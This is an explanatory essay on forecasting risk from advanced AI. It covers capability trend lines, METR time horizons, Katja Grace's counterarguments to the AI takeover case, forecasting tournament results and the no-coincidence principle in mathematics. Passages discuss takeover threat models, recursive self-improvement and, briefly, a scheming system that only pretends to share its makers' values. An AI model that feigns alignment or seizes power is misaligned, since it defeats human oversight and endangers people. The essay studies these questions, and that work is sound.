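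Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) classed AI with electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it as something like a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan keep the comparison for the speed of change in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. AI may well find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers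 rejected the papers.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, society will have more time to notice problems and respond, which lowers the risk. The argument is stronger for new cures and effects on jobs than for an AI takeover. A drug company waits for a trial because the law requires it, but an AI system seizing power illegally wouldn't follow such rules. It would still need laboratories, materials and electricity. The safety that delays provide therefore depends on how many of them come from physical limits and how many from rules.

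### Extending a line

A trend line avoids the choice of class by comparing AI only with its own past. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the record score has risen by about 14 points a year, in nearly a straight line. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026. Extending the line by five months, to 9 November, gives

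162.5 + 14 × 5/12 ≈ 168.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that day, and Epoch's newsletter of 11 November put its score at 174. The line would not have reached 174 until April 2027. A straight line fitted through the thirteen records up to June comes within about 2 points of each, so a 6-point miss is large, even allowing for an error of about 3 points either way in a single score.

The same method would have failed badly in June 2024. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on its release in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130 fifteen months later. Extending that rate of 3 points a year gives about 137 for November 2026. The earlier scores showed no sign that progress would speed up. According to Epoch AI, the record score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models.

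Index points are hard to relate to anything a person might worry about. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses human working time instead. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert needs for a task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

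The growth rate is uncertain too. METR (2026) calculated that the horizon doubled every 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Extending each trend by the 277 days from the release of Opus 4.6 to that of Fable 5.2 gives these horizons:

| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
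|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 13 hours | 32 hours | 176 hours |
| 131 days | 22 hours | 52 hours | 286 hours |
| 89 days | 43 hours | 104 hours | 571 hours |

The highest figure is more than forty times the lowest. METR's tests can't show which is closest, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) gives the last usable measurement as 17 hours, in April, and mentions other studies that suggest 17 weeks or more. The comparison also relies partly on estimated human times. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest.

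A trend line can also fit test results accurately and still mislead about real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that every task has to be one a computer can score, that the tasks involve no cooperation, and that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. Two companies have now published figures from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

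If both measures doubled at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would only be a delay of about five doublings, or 15 months at the fastest of METR's rates and less than three years at the slowest. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continued, it would undermine forecasts that rely on METR's line. But five months is a short period for calculating a growth rate, and the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

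For the capabilities index to keep rising by 14 points a year, companies must keep adding computing power, electricity and data, and each addition must raise the index by as much as before. The tests must also stay hard enough to distinguish the best models, and METR's tests no longer are. In a report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined the supply of computing power, electricity and data up to 2030 and judged that companies could probably overcome each bottleneck.

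The line may also bend upwards again, as it did in 2024. METR investigated Anthropic and found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. TheZvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributes most of this to AI doing AI research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The cause matters for the forecast because spending will eventually reach a limit, while AI that speeds up the work on its successors could make the line even steeper.

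A trend line like this, however accurate, forecasts what AI systems can do. It bears mainly on the first premise of Carlsmith's argument, about when dangerous systems become possible. It doesn't show what those systems would try to do or whether people could stop them.

### Deciding whether to listen

Nobody has time to examine every alarming claim, so people look for signs that a claim is worth examining. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, listed eight sensible rules of thumb that the case for an AI takeover fails at first glance:

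- The warnings come from outsiders such as Elon Musk, not from experts.
- People who raised the alarm about earlier technologies have a poor record.
- Nobody gives a concrete account of how the disaster would happen.
- The idea comes from science fiction.
- No experiment could refute it.
- Extreme predictions usually give way to something more mundane.
- It contradicts the experience of researchers whose own systems are "dumb as doorknobs".
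- It is too far off for anyone to plan for.

Krueger wrote these heuristics from the perspective of someone who barely knows the arguments about AI risk. He thought many of them rested on misunderstandings, but still found it partly reasonable for busy researchers to use them. The rule about outsiders was already out of date when he wrote. The rules about personal experience and distance are less convincing now that AI systems prove famous theorems, but the record of past alarms is still poor.

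One senior safety researcher objected that the list makes sceptics look foolish by attributing to them assumptions its writer knew to be false. Both sides could then read it and feel confirmed. Another reader showed that a rule can look much better when stated carefully. The argument "No experiment could refute it" contains the good point that researchers do better work when they get quick feedback, which a disaster that can happen only once doesn't provide. The lack of such feedback had kept that reader out of the field for years. The argument also contains the bad rule of believing only what tests have already confirmed, which is useless for decisions that must be made before the test.

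Such rules are for deciding whether to examine an argument, and they should count for much less once somebody has examined it. They should still count for something, because a careful reader can miss a flaw. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the rules help to set P(A), the probability that the argument is sound. Suppose somebody finds an argument for near-certain doom convincing, but gives it only a 20% chance of being right because they know that convincing theories about the future often fail. If they would put the risk at 50% without the argument, their estimate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, which is far from certainty but still high.

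### The argument that it is ridiculous

Many people dismiss AI risk as ridiculous without giving a reason. Others can supply reasons for them, and the resulting arguments are better than one might expect.

The first is a trend much longer than Epoch's. Over about 12,000 years, the total value of what people produce and consume has risen roughly along a curve, despite plagues and wars. A person who knew nothing of history might expect the future to contain no humans, since most possible arrangements of matter contain none. To that person, the long rise would be strong evidence for a future with plenty of things that people like, and an argument for doom has to outweigh this evidence.

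But anyone who trusts the curve should expect something unprecedented within about twenty years, rather than business as usual. In one version, output at time t is proportional to 1/(2047 − t)ᵏ, where k is a positive constant. This is a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales against the number of years left until 2047. Predicted output grows without limit as t approaches 2047, and the formula makes no sensible prediction after that. The curve also measures output, which could keep rising in a world run by machines for their own purposes.

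The next reason is a selection effect in which ideas people hear about. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 ideas about the future are true, and that one in ten of both the true and the false ideas appears in science fiction. Suppose also that people hear about an idea only if it is true or makes a good enough story for science fiction. They will then hear 100 true ideas, 10 of which are in science fiction, and 90 false ones, all of which are. An idea they have heard is true 53% of the time, but only 10% of the time if it also appears in science fiction. The association with science fiction is therefore evidence against an idea, but it only cancels the credit the idea gets for being widely known, since 10% is also the share of true ideas in the whole thousand. It also has little force for someone who has examined the reasons for the idea directly.

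Another reason to doubt warnings of disaster is that the people who make them gain attention and donations if others believe them, whether or not they are right. There is similar reason to doubt people who profit from dismissing the warnings, such as the chief executive of a chip maker. An AI researcher whose income and self-respect depend on the work also has a motive to find the warnings absurd.

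### Gaps in the basic case

A more demanding form of scepticism is to examine the argument step by step. Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, does this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She reduces the case for existential risk ("x-risk") to three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and systems with such goals could take control of the future. She then lists more than a dozen gaps in the argument.

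The gap in the first claim concerns what it means to have a goal. Carlsmith's point that power helps with almost any goal applies most clearly to a system that always does whatever best serves one fixed goal, and many useful systems don't work that way. Grace imagines a robot that keeps a house tidy by following a huge number of rules of the form "if X, then do Y". It reliably keeps the house tidy, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it pushes it to become more single-minded. If single-minded systems are as dangerous as the argument assumes, buyers have a reason to prefer the other sort. A reader replied that competition favors single-minded systems, because a system told to make as much money as possible will earn more than one told to behave like a human investor.

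On the second claim, Grace points out that people's values differ too, so an AI system's values needn't match anyone's exactly to be acceptable. The question is how much they would differ. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile because leaving out just one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace answers that a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. The analogy's weakness is that anyone can check a face. Another reader noted that a system has to learn values from behaviour, which includes people's mistakes, and that testing whether it has learned them correctly is much harder. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share its makers' values, which is the worry about scheming.

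The third claim usually rests on the idea that humans rule the Earth because they are intelligent. Grace compares a genius in the Stone Age, who struggles all day for a pot of water, with an average person today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from knowledge that millions of people have built up and shared. Even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years. So one AI system somewhat cleverer than any human shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. This is a good objection to stories about a single system, but it is weaker against many systems working together, and Grace expects AI to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

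### How strong is each force?

Many of these gaps come from treating any force that isn't zero as if it were arbitrarily strong. For example, some arguments conclude that single-minded systems must soon appear because there is some pressure towards them, or that every system must try to take over the world because doing so would help with almost any goal. Grace remarks that taking over the world would also help in finding romance, but would take so much effort that nobody looking for a partner considers it. It might take an AI system much less effort, but anyone making the argument needs to show that it would take little enough.

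The same applies to the idea that AI will improve itself explosively. Suppose each unit of progress by human researchers lets AI systems add r units more, which lets them add r² units, and so on. The total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), as long as r is less than 1.

With r at 0.5, the feedback doubles progress, and with r at 0.9 it multiplies progress by ten. The sum grows without limit only if r is 1 or more. The existence of a feedback loop is therefore weak evidence that an explosion will follow. METR now estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, a kind of estimate that was missing in 2022. If AI caused most of the increase, this suggests that the loop is already strong, but r could rise or fall as the systems improve. TheZvi reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks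 from the published report.

Defenders of the basic case can reasonably reply that a weak but persistent force can produce the same result as a strong one, only later. If companies always earn a little more from systems that pursue goals more single-mindedly, they may end up with very single-minded systems after thirty years instead of three. The delay still matters, but it helps only if people use the extra years to learn how to control such systems.

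### Corporations

Grace's broadest objection is that the basic case proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. Grace applies the reasoning to corporations. They pursue goals because that is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that humanity would want, and maximising revenue is useful for a while but harmful if taken to the limit. Corporations also seek power and can do far more than any individual. By the reasoning of the basic case, they should have taken control of the future from humanity, yet most people regard them as a problem that society can manage.

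One reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order, talk to the press or resign. Corporations may also be less intelligent than a superhuman AI system, or less consistent in what they pursue. Grace accepts that any of these differences might explain why corporations haven't destroyed the world. If one of them does, the danger from AI depends on that difference, and the argument about AI has to include it as a premise.

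The objection therefore weakens the argument without showing that its conclusion is false. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but sees no good argument that it is overwhelmingly likely. The repaired argument is also easier to test. For instance, if corporations stay under control because of their human staff, the risk should grow as companies hand more work and decisions to AI systems that can't resign.

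## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can yet score forecasts of whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100, but researchers have begun to compare the same forecasters' nearer-term predictions, such as those about test results and prices, with what happened.

The largest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people and which ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate probability forecasts in earlier tournaments. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

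### The 2022 tournament

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage and had to explain them in writing. They all answered questions about human extinction and other catastrophes, plus a random selection of shorter-term questions.

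By mid-2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on the results AI systems went on to reach:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
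| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than they got, and the superforecasters were further off on all four.

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* that the first results fell in the far right tail of the forecasts, and that the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low.

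XPT participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, however. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. A forecaster who responded to the AI results by expecting all technology to progress faster would have done even worse on these questions.

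### One surprise or three

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY gives

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. An event with a chance of 1 in 740 seems to show that something was badly wrong with how superforecasters thought about AI. But the multiplication relies on the presumption of independence, and these three results were plainly related. All three tests measure language models, and a better model usually scores higher on all of them. Anyone who had learned in 2022 that the MATH score would be astonishingly high would have raised their forecasts for the other two.

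A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a superforecaster saw a 10% chance that language models would improve very fast, and gave the following probabilities:

| Result | If progress is very fast (10%) | Otherwise (90%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 75% | 2% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 60% | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 90% | 12.3% | 20.1% |
| All three | 40.5% | 0.003% | 4.1% |

Each test has the overall probability the superforecasters gave it, but the chance of all three results is about thirty times the 0.13%. It could be as high as 7.2%, the probability of the least likely result, because all three together can't be more likely than any one of them alone.

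A result with a 4% chance is still a bad miss, but forecasters who answer dozens of questions should expect a few of those. People also picked this result out of 38 afterwards because it was surprising.

The shared cause also makes it harder to say which group understood AI better. The experts' probabilities for the three results multiply to 2.3%, which is 17 times the superforecasters' product. If the results were independent, somebody who had trusted the groups equally should now favour the experts' view of AI by 17 to 1. If one development produced all three, they count for little more than a single result, and each favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 3.5 to 1. That is a modest reason to lean towards the experts on the speed of AI progress.

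### Accuracy on all the questions

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the typical participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecasts.

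Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change will score well through any quiet period but would give no warning before a disaster, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to how well a forecaster or rule would predict catastrophes.

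### Short-term accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The groups were much further apart on the long-term questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts gave 20% and the superforecasters 9%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

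The organisers hoped that argument would bring the experts and superforecasters closer to agreement, and they paid participants for being persuasive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The discussion may also have lost some of the people it needed, as a reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

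The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-term accuracy therefore gave no reason to favor the forecasters who were worried about extinction over those who were not, or the reverse.

This was a weak test, because the answer to a question can favor one forecaster over another only if their forecasts differed. Karger and colleagues found that those most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. If one person puts the risk of extinction at 20% and another at 0.1%, but both expected the same MATH score in 2024, the actual score gives no reason to trust one's extinction estimate over the other's.

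Researchers have also looked at how well participants predict each other's answers as a possible sign of reliability, since organisers can measure this straight away. The participants who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. But this skill is useful evidence of reliability only if the answers being predicted are themselves well founded, and nobody has shown that they are for events this rare.

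### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters look better in a more recent survey. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior; 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. They were also unusually concerned about the danger from AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

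| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
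| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, the one for SWE-Bench Verified was a little too high, and the one for Cybench was clearly wrong. Epoch AI also counted the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but the best known score at the time was 66.3%. The corrected score is nearly 13 points above the forecast.

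The largest error was in the revenue forecasts, partly because the survey gave an old figure for OpenAI. The three companies' revenue actually started at about $6.4 billion. Many people who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion. It grew nearly fivefold, so even people who expected AI to transform the world soon underestimated how much customers would pay for it. The same people expected public concern about technology to rise roughly fivefold, but it rose by about half.

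Several differences help explain why this group did so much better on benchmarks than the XPT participants. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of nearly three. Many of them also had new and very informative data. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 ranked participants answered after that announcement. The group also followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly. We can't tell from the two sets of results which difference mattered most, so it would be premature to conclude that people have learned how to forecast AI.

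The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, also considered what the results imply about when human-level AI will arrive. The forecasters had been about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. But the project found that people who expected it by 2030 had done about as well as people who expected it later, so the results don't favour either date. People can agree on next year's scores even if they disagree about how much those scores matter.

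AI Digest also asked about something closer to catastrophe, namely whether OpenAI would raise its own official ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise in the cybersecurity rating, 65% for one in the rating of models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for one in the rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Here it is

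(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3 ≈ 0.26.

Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to draw a conclusion from, and the outcomes depended on how OpenAI judged its own models. Still, good forecasts of test scores did not come with good forecasts of danger.

### Early results from LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Many questions are about 2030 or 2040, but events have already overtaken some of the forecasts.

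The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a panel's predictions, made in late 2025, of the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks or months of the predictions, before the institute had published them.

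A reader pointed out that the test contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those AI systems had already solved. The forecast was certainly too low, since the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more. But a forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems out of 15, and a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how much faster AI is progressing than experts think.

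Progress also outpaced a forecast for a stricter version of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI system completes 80% of the time. According to gentic.news, leading superforecasters predicted in early May 2026 that the longest such horizon would reach three to four hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached that range before the end of May.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous open problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. Understanding AI reported that in November 2026 Alpöge used Claude to produce a computer-checked proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

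The experts gave this event a 60% chance, so its happening is consistent with their forecast, but it came surprisingly early. If they had thought the chance was the same every year, 60% over the roughly fifteen years to the end of 2040 would imply about 7% for the first fourteen months. Most people would expect the chance to grow as AI improves, which would make the implied figure lower still. So this looks like another underestimate of speed, about as large as the superforecasters' miss on MMLU.

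LEAP panel members have raised their estimates of how important AI will be. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked them to rate AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Nine months of news noticeably changed the superforecasters' views, which had barely moved in 2022 after four months of arguing with experts. Unlike the XPT questions about extinction, this one covers the size of AI's effects but not whether they are good or bad.

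### From test scores to catastrophe

These results are most relevant to when powerful AI will arrive. Someone whose low estimate of the risk depended on slow progress should raise that estimate. For example, raising Carlsmith's first premise, about when dangerous systems become possible, from 65% to 100% and leaving the others unchanged increases his original estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. Testing his other premises requires different evidence, because people could have underestimated progress on every benchmark and still be right that society will keep AI under control.

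Forecasting skill may also not extend to very small probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most forecasting research uses questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%, and that nobody knows how to get good forecasts of rare events. Estimates can also depend on the format of the question. When the institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, which is plausible, but the tournament didn't test this.

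Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be only slight evidence against the higher estimate. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the AI experts' 3% estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters' 0.38% were equally likely to be right. The experts' estimate implies a 97% chance of survival, and the superforecasters' implies 99.62%. If humanity survives, the probability this person assigns to the experts' estimate being right should therefore fall from 50% to 49.3%.

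Questions about events that would precede a catastrophe are more informative. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1.

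That question is again about capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of which kinds of forecaster do best. For estimates of risk, the milestones would have to include harm. LEAP has begun to ask about harm, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers smaller disasters caused by AI, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. People who disagree about whether society would react to a warning in time may well answer these questions differently, and some of the outcomes will be known within a few years.

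## Why a surprising failure should have a reason

When a forecast misses badly, people usually ask what the forecaster overlooked, which assumes that there was something to overlook. Christiano and colleagues assume the same about heuristic arguments in general, so when a good estimate turns out to be badly wrong, they expect to find a consideration that nobody had taken into account. For the pairs x and x + 1, the missing consideration was that one of the two numbers is even. The best evidence for this assumption comes from mathematics, where the facts don't change and anyone can recheck them.

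### The digits of pi

Mathematicians call a number normal if each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion in the long run, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. They are almost certain that π is normal, but nobody has proved it, or even ruled out that all of π's digits from some point on are 0 or 1.

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2023) explains this confidence with his no-coincidence principle, under which any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. Any bias in the digits of π would therefore have a reason, and almost every reason Gowers can imagine would make the bias clear within the first million digits.

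The known digits of pi show no bias. There were 62.8 trillion of them when Gowers wrote, and 314 trillion by March 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Pi*. The mathematician Michael Kleber found that every string of 13 digits has appeared by about the 294.4 trillionth place. Random digits would need about 305 trillion places, give or take 13 trillion, from the formula N(ln N + 0.58) with N = 10¹³ strings.

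Gowers is less sure that a reason would always have a visible effect early on. For example,

e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925…

Someone who computed e^(π√163) to only twelve decimal places would conclude that it is a whole number. It isn't, but it comes so close because it can be written as a sum that begins 640320³ + 744, and all the later terms are tiny. This pattern lasts for a long time and then stops, whereas a bias in the digits of π would have to start after trillions of digits with no pattern. Gowers finds it very hard to imagine a proof that this happens.

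Since π either is normal or isn't, Gowers takes "almost certainly" normal to mean that a reason for a bias in its digits is unlikely to exist. He also suggests that, on average, the greater a coincidence is, the easier it is to find the reason for it. If so, a long search that finds no reason is evidence that there is none.

Gowers limits the principle to natural statements. The first twelve decimals of π are 141592653589, and random digits would match that string only once in a trillion tries. The match needs no explanation, because whoever wrote the statement copied the string from π.

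### Chebyshev's bias

Every prime above 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and there is no obvious reason for either to be more common. In 1853 the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that a remainder of 3 is slightly more common.

| Primes up to | Remainder 1 | Remainder 3 | Lead of 3 | Lead expected from squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 13 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 609 | 619 | 10 | 12 |
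| 1,000,000 | 39,175 | 39,322 | 147 | 84 |
| 100,000,000 | 2,880,504 | 2,880,950 | 446 | 614 |

None of these leads is remarkable by itself. If a coin toss decided each prime's remainder, one side would often be 200 or 300 ahead by a million. The surprise is that 3 leads at more than 99% of all stopping points, measured on a logarithmic scale, whereas with coin tosses each side would lead half the time in the long run.

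The lead comes from the squares of primes. The square of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, since (2k + 1)² = 4k(k + 1) + 1. The functions that mathematicians use to study primes also count powers of primes, with each square counting as half a prime. By a heuristic argument, this fuller count should divide evenly between the remainders 1 and 3. Since the squares all leave a remainder of 1, more of the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3. The expected lead is half the number of odd primes up to √N, shown in the last column, and the actual lead fluctuates around it.

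Mathematicians understood the reason for the bias long before they could prove it, although Christiano and colleagues believe that even recognising this argument took many decades. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* notes that the known proof of the bias assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis supplies part of what was missing. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are divided among remainders. The usual derivation of the 99% figure also assumes that there are no simple arithmetic relations among the zeros of these functions, which is a separate question.

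### How large a miss can be luck

Some surprises have no reason behind them. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, added them to a million and got 1,006,441. This number is prime, but so are about 7% of numbers of that size, so its being prime needs no explanation. The number e begins 2.718281828, with 1828 twice in a row. The chance of such a repetition at a given place is 1 in 10,000, but people would have noticed many other patterns in many other famous constants, so this one needs no explanation either.

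The philosopher Marc Lange argues in *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* that a surprising result in mathematics is a coincidence only if it combines truths that have no common explanation, although each may have its own.

Christiano and colleagues suggest basing the amount of luck to allow on the length of the statement. If a statement φ takes |φ| bits to write in binary, there are at most about 2^|φ| statements of the same length. If well-calibrated reasoning gives each of them a probability below 2^(−|φ|), at most about one should turn out to be true. Luck can therefore explain a true statement with a probability of around 2^(−|φ|), but not one with a much lower probability.

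By this rule, the near-integer above was probably not luck. Its formula has about nine symbols, and an alphabet of 16 symbols gives 16⁹, or 69 billion, strings of that length. An arbitrary number has about a 1.5 in a trillion chance of being this close to an integer. Even if every string were a meaningful formula, the expected number this close to an integer would be only 0.1. Most of the strings are nonsense, so the expected number is even lower.

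### Soundness

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues ask whether a heuristic estimator could exist for which every true statement has a reason. Imagine a debate about a statement φ. The statement is heuristically implausible if its opponents can present arguments that push its estimated probability as close to zero as they like, and its defenders have no reply that raises it again. An estimator is sound if no true statement is implausible in this sense. In symbols, every true φ must satisfy

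inf sup Ẽ(φ) > 0,

where Ẽ(φ) is the estimate, "inf" stands for the opponents' best set of arguments and "sup" for the best reply to it.

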